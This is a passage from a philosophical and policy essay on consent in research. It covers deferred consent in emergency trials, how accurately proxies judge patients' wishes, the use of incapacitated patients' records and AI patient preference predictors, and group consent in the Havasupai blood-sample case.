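Earlier defenders had described a person who comes to welcome or approve of the interference, and critics took them to mean gratitude. Chwang thinks this is the wrong attitude, because people often consent to things they don't want, such as dinner at a friend's favourite restaurant when they would prefer another. They can also be glad of things they never consented to. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. When you find out, you may be glad the bag was thrown in and still demand that the prankster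 pay for your soaked belongings.

Chwang thinks that demand shows you haven't consented. On his account, consent requires an attitude of not minding, in the sense of giving up the right to press charges or claim compensation. He leaves open whether the person must also express it. In his example, a graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish to be cited, but he didn't mind, and told the student so. Having no attitude is different from not minding, so even on this account a patient who never hears about a trial has not consented to it.

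He defends this view by arguing that each objection to later consent also applies to prior consent. For example, people may approve of the past because they remember it too favourably, but they also imagine the future too favourably. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks later consent can never have any force, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the problems are much worse for later consent.

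### Is later consent incoherent?

Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" how agreement today could remove a right that someone had yesterday, and wondered whether it required backward causation. Chwang replied that there is nothing mysterious about not minding something after it has happened. He is right that no backward causation is needed. For example, an author who writes a sequel makes her earlier novel the first in a series without changing its text.

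It is much less clear that not minding afterwards has the same effect as permission beforehand. When a lender forgives a debt, the borrower stops owing the money, but he did owe it until then. Giving up a claim to compensation looks similar, since the claim must exist before someone can give it up. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, borrows an example from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff in which an owner's later approval of a theft does not turn it into borrowing.

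Sun (2025) gives a harder case in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*. A man who needs surgery on a broken nose tells the surgeon not to do any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does it anyway, and the man loves his new nose. Sun thinks the surgeon still seriously wronged him. In another version, the man wakes up upset and only stops minding after some years. On Chwang's account, the surgeon then turns out to have done nothing wrong, which is hard to believe. If the man asked in the second year whether the surgeon had wronged him, the answer would depend on how he would feel in the fifth.

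Witmer-Rich (2011) argues in *It's Good to be Autonomous* that whether later consent makes sense depends on what consent is for. If its purpose is to give people control over what happens to them, later consent comes too late. But if we ask for consent because people are the best judges of their own interests, a later answer may be better than an earlier one, just as you can judge a film better after seeing it.

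British and American criminal law does not recognize consent given after the act, except in rare property cases. In a Georgia case of 1908, a man had ridden someone else's mule without permission. The owner offered him a choice between a whipping and paying for the animal, and he paid. Prosecutors charged him anyway, but the court overturned his conviction because the owner had acquiesced, and it limited the ruling to private property wrongs. Even this exception looks more like a settlement between the two men than permission given afterwards.

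### What if the person dies first?

If later consent can make an act right, then whether the act was right could depend on whether lightning kills the patient before anyone asks her, which seems odd. Chwang answers that we can judge an act either by how things actually turn out or by what the person acting could reasonably expect. If we go by how things turn out, chance can undermine prior consent too. Someone might fake the evidence of a patient's agreement, so that a careful surgeon operates on a woman who in fact refused. If we go by reasonable expectations, that surgeon acted properly, and so did a doctor who had good reason to expect an agreement that death prevented. Critics of later consent must judge it by the same standard they use for prior consent.

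That is fair, but it implies, as Chwang accepts, that on the lenient standard the justified expectation of consent permits the act and the consent itself makes no difference. The doctor would be equally justified whether the patient went on to agree, refuse or die. The cases also differ in practice, because the surgeon could have asked the woman, whereas nobody can check an answer that doesn't exist yet. Chwang grants that later consent may often be too uncertain to rely on.

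### What if the act changes the person's mind?

A mad scientist could brainwash people into approving of whatever he had done to them. Chwang treats this partly as a problem about people changing their minds, which can also happen before an act. The most recent opinion doesn't always count most, since a sober refusal yesterday may outweigh a drunken yes today. Similarly, what people thought before being brainwashed counts for more than what they think afterwards.

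Children raised in a cult are a harder case because they never had an earlier opinion. Chwang argues that agreement, whether given before or after the act, doesn't count if someone produced it by bypassing the person's reasoning. He admits that he hasn't worked out which causes of agreement are acceptable.

His reply deals with brainwashing, but some influences are subtler. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) discusses a patient who consents to surgery after their society has led them to believe that an unproductive life is worthless. It treats this consent as less than fully effective, even though the patient may have reasoned well from that belief.

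In an emergency trial, the result of the treatment can also shape the patient's opinion of it, since a patient who recovers is more likely to be pleased with what the doctors did than one left disabled. If the trial assigned treatment at random, chance may have decided who recovered. If patients' later attitudes determined whether it was right to enrol them, researchers could enrol two people in the same way and wrong only the one with the bad result. Chwang's test does not rule this out, because nobody manipulated either patient.

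### Would it license rape?

Chwang's last case is Don Juan, who has sex with women who refuse him, confident that they will change their minds afterwards. This is rape, whatever the women later feel. Chwang suggests that we are probably imagining women who later welcome what happened, which isn't the same as consenting to it. If a woman never welcomed it but eventually stopped minding, he writes, "arguably Don Juan was permitted after all". This is not believable, because a victim who decides not to press charges does not make the rape permissible.

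His better reply is that having sex with a woman who agreed yesterday but refuses today is also rape, yet nobody concludes from this that prior consent is worthless. He infers that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal often outweighs consent given at another time.

But the refusal can't be the whole explanation, because it is also wrong to have sex with a sleeping stranger in the hope that she will agree when she wakes. Witmer-Rich examined three nineteenth-century cases that the legal scholar Peter Westen had cited as accepting a sleeping woman's later consent, and found that none of them rested on such consent. The sleeper and the patient in cardiac arrest are both unconscious, and neither has refused. But the sleeper loses nothing if the man waits and asks, while the patient may die if treatment is delayed. The urgency and purpose of the treatment must therefore make it permissible,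 since the prospect of later consent could be the same in both cases.

### Why a right has to bind people beforehand

Gunderson argues that a right would give people "scant protection" if they could waive it afterwards, because everyone would have to wait and see whether a violation had occurred. People would also lose control over what others may do to them. Requiring others to be very confident of later agreement before they act would not restore that control, because an accurate prediction could still override the right. The surgeon who reshaped the nose was confident, and in the first version of the case he was correct.

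Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, asks why a refusal today outweighs consent given earlier. Alfred has booked a friend to pierce his ear, but loses his nerve on the morning of the appointment. The friend knows that Alfred always regains his courage later and will say the piercing would have been fine. Piercing his ear would still be wrong. The obvious explanation is Alfred's autonomy, but Dougherty points out that following his earlier decision would also let him govern his own life.

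Dougherty therefore compares possible rules. A rule that puts present refusal above past or future consent lets people change their minds when they learn more. It is also easy to follow, because you can usually ask the person in front of you. Rules based on past or future consent would lead to mistakes, because memories of what someone agreed to last week are unreliable and the future is hard to predict.

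He makes an exception for people who are not in a suitable state of mind. If a patient chooses surgery without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop, he thinks the surgeon may plausibly continue. Sun disagrees. She argues that pain and fear are good reasons to withdraw consent, and that stopping when someone would have wanted you to continue is a less serious mistake than continuing against their will. She concludes that the standard for giving consent should be high and the standard for withdrawing it low. If Sun is right, researchers have a reason to stop when a frightened patient pulls away from the needle, even if the patient lacks the capacity to consent.

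None of this helps doctors decide what to do with an unconscious patient who has expressed no view. Dougherty's rule works well because we can usually ask people, but doctors can't ask this patient.

### Three grounds for acting first

Doctors who act before they can ask a patient for consent might appeal to **expected consent**, a prediction that she will agree later. They might appeal to **hypothetical consent**, the claim that she would agree if she were awake and informed, whether or not anyone ever asks her. Or they might appeal to her **benefit**, which involves no claim about what she would say.

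Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, discusses two reasons to doubt that hypothetical consent matters. One is that it isn't consent, just as water that would have been there in other circumstances doesn't relieve thirst. The other is that it seems redundant. If an unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself.

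Enoch replies by comparing two unconscious patients who need blood and would benefit equally from surviving, one of whom is a Christian Scientist with a strong religious commitment against transfusions. If only benefit mattered, treating one would be morally no different from treating the other, but it plainly is different. A patient's reasons for agreeing may also not matter. She might fear death, defer to doctors or want to finish a philosophy paper, and the transfusion could be permissible simply because she would say yes.

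He separates two concerns that people conflate as autonomy. **Sovereignty** is having the final say. **Nonalienation** is, roughly, not having one's life go against one's deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, but not sovereignty, because the patient hasn't decided anything. This seems right, provided we imagine asking her the right question. Someone who would accept a transfusion might still object to a trial that picks her treatment by chance.

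The benefit argument goes back to John Stuart Mill, who thought you may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. Chwang explains this by the man's later consent. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* has a better explanation, which is that the man doesn't know about the danger and presumably doesn't want to fall in the river. If he is angry afterwards, it would be wrong to seize him again, but the first seizure was not wrong as long as his rescuer didn't know he would object.

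Burkard, in *The Importance of Using Deferred Proxy Consent in Emergency Clinical Research* (2018), defends emergency trials on similar grounds, but overstates the case by suggesting that patients will die if doctors can't enrol them, since patients outside a trial still get standard treatment. Burkard also concedes that participants are no more certain to benefit than not to. Joining can be compatible with a patient's own interests, but the main reason to run the trial is usually to help later patients.

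### If 90 out of 100 would agree

Suppose researchers enrol 100 unconscious patients, of whom 90 would agree if asked afterwards. The researchers can be 90% confident that any one patient would agree, but they also know that ten would object, and they don't know which ten.

Whether 90% is enough depends on how much worse it is to enroll an unwilling patient than to leave out a willing one. Let *p* be the chance that a patient would agree, *b* the loss from leaving out a willing patient, and *w* the badness of enrolling an unwilling one. Enrolling has the lower expected loss when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*w*, or *p* > *w*/(*w* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything above 50% is enough. If enrolling an unwilling patient is nine times as bad, the expected losses are equal at 90%, and if it is twenty times as bad, researchers need more than 95%.

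Leaving out a willing patient is probably a less serious mistake than including an unwilling one, because the willing patient has much less to complain about. So 90% might justify comparing two standard fluids but not testing a dangerous experimental operation. Gunderson's account of rights suggests a deeper objection, that rights exist partly to protect people from this kind of trade-off. That objection is strongest when *b* consists mostly of benefits to future patients.

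Agreement can also vary between groups within the average. Suppose 20 of the 100 belong to a religious community in which 6 would object, while only 4 of the other 80 would. Agreement is then 70% inside the community and 95% outside it. Researchers who know that a patient belongs to the community can't rely on the overall 90% for that patient.

If any of the ten have made their objection known, for example on a medical bracelet, researchers must leave them out. Even if enrolling the others was reasonable, researchers must promptly tell them what happened and immediately stop anything still going on, and they probably owe them an apology. Similarly, a driver who swerves across a garden to avoid a child does the right thing but still owes the gardener some compensation for the damaged flowers.

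If the researchers know that nobody will ever ask the patients, they can no longer expect 90 of them to consent. The 90% figure is unchanged, but it is now an estimate of what patients *would* say if asked, so the researchers are relying on hypothetical consent. On Chwang's account, a patient who never hears of the trial has not consented, but Carter's condition about being disposed to consent would still cover the 90.

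If nobody will ask the patients afterwards, the benefit argument for enrolling them still holds, but the ten are worse off. They can't leave, complain or get an explanation, and nobody will find out if there were really forty of them. Researchers therefore owe patients more in advance, including stricter limits on risk and an easy way to refuse. Researchers can't be blamed for not asking patients who died within the hour, as many did in the INCEPTION trial. But if the patients are alive and easy to reach, researchers who don't bother to ask take away the only remedy the ten had.

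### Permission for what comes next

Deferred consent makes most sense as permission to continue. Burkard describes it this way when a relative gives it.

Whatever justifies enrolling the patient must already be true when she is enrolled, and it doesn't change when she wakes up. The researchers can't ask her in time, they know of no objection, the expected risk is reasonable compared with ordinary care, and the trial is worth doing. Evidence about what similar patients would say helps to show that the trial doesn't go against her values.

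Her answer determines what may happen next, such as further treatment, follow-up visits and the use of her data. If she says yes, the researchers may carry on, and she may also give up any complaint about how she was enrolled. If she says no, they must stop treating her as a participant. But her refusal doesn't show that enrolling her was wrong, just as the anger of the man on the bridge doesn't show that his rescuer should have let him fall.

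Later consent therefore settles less than Chwang hoped, and sometimes very little. If the treatment was a single injection, by the time the patient can speak she can decide only about follow-up and her data. A form asking her to agree to "take part" would then be misleading, because she already has. It would be more honest to tell her what the researchers did and why they didn't wait, and then ask what they may do now.

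## Who decides about the records of patients who cannot decide?

A patient in intensive care leaves a detailed record of blood pressure readings, drugs, scans and the notes that doctors and nurses wrote about her. Researchers who study that record can harm her without touching her body. If the record leaks, a neighbour may learn that she was in hospital after an overdose, or an insurer might use it to charge her more. Even if it never leaks, the research may offend her, perhaps because she would never have helped the company paying for it.

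Doctors can justify enrolling a patient in cardiac arrest in a trial without consent partly because she may die while they seek it. That reason doesn't apply to research that uses only data, because a researcher can wait a week to open a file without putting anyone's life at risk. People who want to use records without consent usually argue instead that the risk is small and that they can't practicably ask everyone.

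### How the records reach researchers

The simplest route is to ask a relative. In a dementia survey described in *Prevalence, aetiology, and service mapping of dementia in rural Uganda*, the closest relative or carer can agree for a person who can't consent, but researchers leave out anyone who shows disagreement, in words or otherwise. If researchers use only a person's records, the person has no interview in which to object, and so depends much more on the relative's answer. Dalpé, Thorogood and Knoppers (2019), in *A Tale of Two Capacities*, question whether it is feasible to seek the person's own agreement to data sharing, because the decision is complex and the risk comparatively low. They add that the law doesn't always make clear who may decide for an adult in research.

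People can also decide for themselves by writing an advance research directive while they still have capacity. It gives instructions about research that may happen after they lose it. These directives often fail in practice. According to Dalpé and colleagues, laws on advance directives often cover only certain decisions, such as treatment, so it may be unclear whether a directive binds researchers. The person writing one also has to guess what researchers will want. Someone who agreed to "Alzheimer's research" in 2010 probably did not have language models in mind. *We need to think about data governance for dementia research* points out that consent is hard to make meaningful when nobody can predict the future uses or users of the data.

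A similar problem arises when a participant loses capacity partway through a study. Dalpé and colleagues think her consent to the use of her data should arguably still count, as a written statement of what she wanted, but they ask whether a relative should be able to override it. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* explains that under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, researchers must ask a relative or similar adviser whether she would have wanted to continue, even if only follow-up remains. If the adviser thinks not, they must withdraw her and destroy or de-identify her data, unless she had specifically agreed to stay in the study after losing capacity. Whether her own decision stands can therefore depend on one extra sentence in the consent form. Allowing researchers to de-identify the data instead of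 destroying it is also odd, because removing her name addresses a fear of exposure but not an objection to the research.

For large collections of old records, researchers often seek a waiver of consent. *Data Procurement and Consent*, by Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, lists the American conditions for federally funded research on identifiable data. The research must carry no more than minimal risk, must not harm patients' rights and welfare, and must be impracticable to do with either consent or unidentifiable data. Researchers must also inform people afterwards "whenever appropriate". The committee's review protects patients, but they may never learn what happened to their data. Some get only a general notice about research when they register at the hospital, the paper notes, and a patient who arrives unconscious won't read it.

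Finally, researchers can remove names, addresses and other identifying details. In the United States this can take a study outside these consent rules, because they apply only to people whom researchers can readily identify. Removing these details protects patients against casual exposure, but a detailed medical history may still point to one person. A man who broke his hip and was in hospital with a snakebite in the same month is easy to recognise without his name. *How to Elucidate Consent-Free Research Use of Medical Data* describes a further difficulty for large national projects. Their records are most useful if researchers can link them to data from other sources, so the projects can't fully anonymise them first.

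### Why leaving people out can also wrong them

These safeguards can keep people out of research, which may also be unfair to them. Dalpé and colleagues argue from distributive justice that doctors need evidence from studies of people with dementia to treat them well. If researchers study only people who can consent, patients with advanced dementia will receive treatments that nobody has tested on people like them. The 2016 international guidelines quoted in *Planning Ahead for Dementia Research Participation* therefore say that adults who can't consent "must be included" in health research unless there is a good scientific reason to exclude them.

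Leaving out the records of patients who lack capacity is also a decision made without their consent. If a woman told her family for years that she wanted to help find a cure, excluding her records overrides the only relevant wish anyone knows of.

This argument supports only research that is relevant to the people it includes. Dalpé and colleagues say that enrolling people who lack capacity in a study with no particular relevance to them could be exploitation. That limit is hard to enforce for data, because once researchers have shared a brain scan, others can use it for almost anything. But sharing also has a special advantage for this group, because data about people who are hard to study is scientifically more valuable, and reusing a result may spare another patient a lumbar puncture.

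In 2018 Adrian Thorogood and colleagues published recommendations on sharing dementia data for the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which develops standards for sharing genetic and health data. EANpages' *Lancet commentary highlights recommendations developed by Global Alliance for Genomics and Health* (2019) reports that a director at the patient organisation Alzheimer Europe co-wrote them, and that the chair of its working group of people with dementia contributed. The recommendations aim to support people with dementia in making decisions, protect them from exploitation and promote the common good. Researchers should presume that a person with dementia has capacity until there is evidence otherwise. *Peer support meeting of people with dementia* follows this rule.

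Thorogood and colleagues favour broad consent, in which people agree to a range of unspecified future uses, usually with continuing oversight. This suits dementia because someone with an early diagnosis can agree while she still has capacity. But it leaves later decisions to whoever oversees the data, so it is more like appointing a trustee than agreeing to a study. The presumption of capacity also relies on researchers noticing when someone has lost it. *Determining capacity of people with dementia to take part in research*, a survey of researchers in England and Wales, found that they had little practical guidance on judging capacity.

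People with dementia seem to support sharing their data. Alzheimer Europe's *Dementia Research Participation and Data Sharing in Europe* (2026) found generally positive attitudes, provided that only trusted recipients get the data and they protect participants' privacy. Gates Ventures paid for the report and has an interest in the subject, since one of its staff is interim head of a data-sharing platform that the report describes. People with more advanced dementia are also under-represented in dementia research, so studies may miss the views of those least able to decide.

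*Informed consent in dementia research* (2025) draws on a meeting of 29 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and their supporters. Participants found consent forms too long and doubted that people would understand the sections on data security. One said there was often no time to discuss the form with family, so "sometimes you sign out of desperation".

It isn't clear when European law requires researchers to ask for consent. Alzheimer Europe says that under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, participants must actively consent to the reuse of their data after a study ends. But Dalpé and colleagues describe an exception for scientific research that covers adults who lack capacity. Alzheimer Europe also lists inconsistent interpretation of the GDPR as an obstacle to sharing data.

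### How often proxies misjudge the patient

A proxy's permission means more if the proxy knows what the patient would have said. In the 2006 review, proxies were wrong about a third of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes the 16 studies behind this figure. Researchers asked patients what they would want in an imagined situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked each proxy to predict the patient's answer. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain the patient's life.

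Nobody can ask a patient in a coma what she wants, so these studies compare the proxy's guess with what the patient said beforehand about a hypothetical case. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that proxies guess less accurately in real cases, when they are frightened or grieving.

In these studies, proxies whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law assigned, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. Other evidence on these discussions is mixed. *I Wish I Knew* also reports that they may make little difference, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review in which the median accuracy was 71%, includes a 1994 study that linked them to a 29% increase in accuracy. Proxies may also err because they can't set their own attitudes aside. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some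 mistakes come from differences in how willing patient and proxy are to take risks.

A percentage can also make proxies look better than they are. A study of imagined strokes, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, which shares its main title with the 2006 review, asked 200 pairs whether the patient would choose a standard clot-dissolving drug or a randomised trial:

| | Patient would join | Patient would not join |
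|---|---|---|
| **Proxy predicts yes** | 9 | 18 |
| **Proxy predicts no** | 34 | 139 |

The proxies were right in 148 cases out of 200, or 74%. But someone who knew nothing about the patients and always answered "no" would have been right in 157 cases, or 78.5%. Statisticians correct for chance agreement with kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Here *p*ₒ is 0.74 and *p*ₑ is about 0.71, so κ is about 0.11. Of the 43 patients who would have joined the trial, the proxies identified only 9.

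This evidence is closer to the question of records than the coma scenarios are, because it is about research. If relatives often refuse on behalf of people who would have agreed, proxy consent will exclude many willing patients as well as protect unwilling ones. But proxies may be better or worse at predicting whether a patient would share old scans than at predicting whether the patient would join a stroke trial.

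### How AI models learn from patients' records

Developers can train a model on medical records in much the same way as on text. They turn each diagnosis, drug and procedure into a code and arrange each patient's codes chronologically. The model learns to predict what comes next. After codes for diabetes and failing kidneys, for instance, it might give a high probability to dialysis. *Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2025) describes one such model trained on 6.5 million records. Another model, trained on the histories of 3.7 million people, generates artificial patients. Researchers who used this artificial data for five prediction tasks did at least as well as with real data. Artificial records could let later researchers avoid handling real ones, but somebody still has to decide whether the generator may learn from real patients.

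A model trained on medical records learns what happened to patients, which may not be what they wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in the record matched patients' stated wishes only 30.2% of the time.

The best-known open database of intensive care records is MIMIC, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston created. Its third version covers more than 46,000 patients treated between 2001 and 2012. Ethics committees at both institutions approved it and waived consent because the project did not affect anyone's care and staff had removed identifying details. Staff also shifted each patient's dates by a random amount. Researchers who want the data must take a course on research with human subjects and promise not to try to identify anyone.

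Under the waiver, nobody had to ask the patients or their relatives, so they had no chance to refuse. Researchers could never have asked the patients who died in intensive care, but they could have written to many who recovered. A more recent dispute is about what users do with the data. In 2023 PhysioNet, the site that distributes MIMIC, warned users that pasting records into services such as ChatGPT breaks the agreement they signed. Once thousands of researchers can download a database, protecting it depends heavily on whether they keep such agreements.

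The English project Foresight is far larger, and the health service keeps its data in one place. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the model on records of about 57 million people, covering more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. According to the *Foresight AI case study* by NHS England, which runs the country's health service, the data and the model stay inside a secure computing environment, and the companies that supply the computing power can't see either. NHS England says the project went through rigorous approval and that members of the public helped approve and shape it. It also argues that data on the whole population lets researchers study rare diseases and minority groups, which smaller datasets often miss.

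Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that in 2025 leaders of family doctors (GPs) objected to NHS England training an AI model on GP data collected for Covid-19 research, saying they had not known about it. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

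NHS England defended Foresight mainly by pointing to its privacy controls, but the doctors were also asking whether patients had provided their data for this purpose, which better security can't settle. Their question is reasonable because NHS England describes Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes following the pandemic, but also says the team hopes to expand it beyond Covid-19 research.

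A case study on NHS England's website, last edited in July 2025, describes Foresight as paused. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, says that the project was paused because it had broken the rules, that the researchers' 2026 preprint contains no checked results, and that the investigation's report does not seem to be public. The group also says that the records are still personal data despite being de-identified, and that the regulator agrees. These are a critic's claims, but NHS England could answer several of them by publishing the report.

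Patients in England can use a National Data Opt-Out, though medConfidential says that projects work around their choices. It is hard to see how anyone could have refused Foresight, when even GP leaders didn't know it used GP data. A patient with advanced dementia would also have needed someone else to opt out for her. The rules may soon change, because the government's Health Bill would abolish NHS England. medConfidential (2026) expects opt-outs to apply mostly to academic research and probably not to commercial or government uses, although the public worries least about academic research and most about those other uses.

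### Could a model stand in for the patient?

If relatives often guess patients' wishes wrong, a computer might predict them better. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for relatives in the same scenarios, which were probably easier than average. But it makes the same prediction for everyone in the same condition, so it is always wrong about people who would want doctors to keep them alive in a permanent coma.

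*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposes a model of one patient. Developers would further train a language model on her emails, social media posts, medical records and, ideally, answers to questions about her values. They could give medical material more weight by repeating it more often in training. Her family and doctors could then ask the model which treatment she would want, how strongly, and how far she would want her family involved. When the proposal appeared, nobody had built or formally tested such a model. Its supporters cited related results, such as a model trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work whose answers to new questions were convincingly similar to his own.

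The case for a model trained on the patient's own words is that few people write advance directives and many relatives find these decisions distressing. Such a model could also reflect her views where they differ from those of most people like her. But the proposal sets a low standard by requiring the model to do only somewhat better than relatives, whose accuracy "seems to hover around chance". Shalowitz's rule already matched relatives without using anyone's emails. A personal model would have to beat the rule by enough to justify the intrusion.

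Some critics argue that a machine can't respect a patient's autonomy because it doesn't appreciate her reasons. Supporters answer that we don't demand this of relatives. If a husband accurately reports what his wife told him last month, we accept his answer even if he never understood why she felt that way. This is a good reply if the model is as reliable as the husband, but he is reporting a decision she made, while the model is inferring one she may never have made. Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, doubts that such a prediction can respect the autonomy of someone who has lost capacity. He thinks there are better reasons to build these tools: they could honour the patient's identity and ease the burden on her relatives.

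The supporters themselves warn that a language model may sound confident whether or not it has good evidence. They suggest making it report its uncertainty, but those reports are hard to check because nobody can find out what the incapacitated patient would have chosen.

Families and patients may also disagree about who should be in charge. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced proxies supported the idea of a predictor, but many thought proxies should decide how to use it. Some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities. The other five would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. But in a study cited in the proposal, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives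 often don't know their wishes.

Ideally, the patient agrees to the model while she has capacity and says which of her writings it may use. If she never did, the proposal lists four options: asking a proxy, using only public information that data protection law doesn't restrict, going ahead anyway, or not building the model. Its supporters don't choose between them, except to say developers should at first follow existing law and ethical standards.

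A proxy is the most natural person to ask, but the model is being built because proxies often misjudge what patients want. A daughter who can't predict whether her mother would accept a feeding tube may not know whether her mother would want her letters used to train the model. The letters also contain other people's secrets, which neither woman can consent to sharing. Using only public posts avoids some of these problems, but people may write differently in public than they would about their own death.

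The model could perhaps predict whether the mother would have agreed to it, but only after someone had built it from her letters. If it predicted that she would have refused, the developers could delete it, but they would already have done what she objected to. Without her earlier permission, the safest choice is to leave her private writing alone and ask the people who knew her, even though they will sometimes be wrong.

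## Can a people give or refuse consent as a people?

Relatives, ethics committees and patients themselves all decide about one person at a time, but some data describes a whole people. When researchers publish a finding about a small tribe, it also applies to members who contributed nothing and whom nobody asked for consent. The best-known example involves the Havasupai, who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, though accounts of their case differ on important details.

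### The Havasupai blood samples

In 1989 a member of the Havasupai tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University (ASU), to look into what seemed to be an epidemic of diabetes. Martin had worked with the tribe since 1963. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' opinion in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), he brought in the geneticist Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, though he didn't rule it out. Almost immediately, she prepared a successful grant application to study schizophrenia in the tribe.

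In March 1990 the researchers presented a diabetes study to the Tribal Council. *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (Burger, 2009) reports the allegation that over several meetings they never revealed any plan to study anything else. The council approved the project, and the researchers took blood from more than 200 people, according to the court. Some later accounts say about 400, but the court's figure fits the count in *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* (Kabata, 2024) of about 100 donors in June 1990 and 130 more in the following years. The tribe had about 650 members in 2010, so roughly a third of it gave blood.

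The consent form described research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", which is broad enough to include schizophrenia, but the donors believed they were helping with diabetes. *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* says everyone signed the form, while Kabata says the researchers did not seek written consent. ASU's ethics committee had approved studies of both diabetes and schizophrenia, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. This approval, the usual safeguard, did not ensure that the donors knew about the schizophrenia research.

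The diabetes study soon failed. In November 1991 Markow reported that members of the tribe varied too little genetically for her to conclude that genes explained the disease. Researchers at ASU and elsewhere kept using the samples for years, producing at least four doctoral dissertations, along with papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia, though the Havasupai believe that they originated in the Grand Canyon. A later investigation counted 23 publications based on the blood, 15 of them unrelated to diabetes.

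In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a tribal member, attended a student's dissertation defence at ASU and asked how he had obtained the donors' permission, but got no clear answer. Martin, who had thought the project was long over, told the Tribal Council that ASU might have mishandled the samples. In May the tribe banished ASU's professors and employees from the reservation. The following year the tribe and 52 of its members filed separate lawsuits.

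No court held a trial on whether the donors had consented. A federal court dismissed several claims, including those the tribe brought for its members, but let the tribe pursue its own claims, such as fraud and breach of fiduciary duty. A state court then dismissed both lawsuits because the plaintiffs' letters had not given facts to support the sums they demanded. The Arizona Court of Appeals reversed that decision in 2008, but its ruling was about whether the letters were adequate, so it sets no precedent on consent.

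The two sides settled in April 2010. In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a formal apology, the return of the blood to the tribe as a whole, and plans to work together on health and education, including seeking money to build a clinic and a high school. Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010) gives the payment as $700,000 to 41 individual members, an average of about $17,000 each.

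### What the donors' consent could not cover

Part of this wrong is familiar, in that people agreed to one use of their blood and researchers also used it for others. A clearer consent form or a second request could have prevented that.

But suppose every donor had knowingly agreed to the migration and inbreeding studies. None of them could then complain about the use of their own blood. The other 400 or so members had given no blood, so they had nothing to withdraw, yet a university would still have published papers about inbreeding among them and challenged their account of where they came from.

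Making donors anonymous doesn't solve this. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that a group can still suffer stigma if its name stays attached to the samples. A paper on inbreeding among the Havasupai, for example, still describes the tribe even if nobody can name a donor. Researchers could remove the tribe's name too, but then the tribe would learn nothing from the data, and later users couldn't tell whom to ask about it.

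An unwelcome finding about a people's origins is arguably not a harm they may veto. Geologists contradict religious accounts of the Earth's age without asking any church. The Havasupai have the narrower and stronger complaint that researchers obtained their blood by offering help with diabetes, then used it in research that contradicted their beliefs. That complaint doesn't depend on a general right to be spared unwelcome science. The research may also have made diabetes harder to treat, since, according to the members' lawyers, many of their clients now feared going to the clinic or giving blood for a diagnosis.

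Group permission at the start would not have been enough either. Kabata describes a Canadian case in which the leaders of the Nuu-chah-nulth and each donor signed consent forms for a study of arthritis. In 1985 a researcher at the University of British Columbia collected 833 vials of their blood. He found no genetic link, then took the blood with him to the University of Utah and later to Oxford, where other researchers used it to study viruses and population genetics. The Nuu-chah-nulth found out in 2000, had the samples returned to the Canadian university in 2004, and set up their own research ethics committee. They had given permission properly but had no control over the blood once it left. This helps explain why the frameworks Indigenous peoples have since written focus on who holds data and who may reuse it.

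### Free, prior and informed consent

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples on 13 September 2007. *Crystallography in Open Science and its open educational resources* notes that the declaration is a non-binding resolution. Its best-known standard is free, prior and informed consent, which means that a people must be able to decide without pressure, before the project begins, and with the relevant facts. The people decides through its own representative institutions, so a company can't satisfy the standard by collecting signatures from individual residents.

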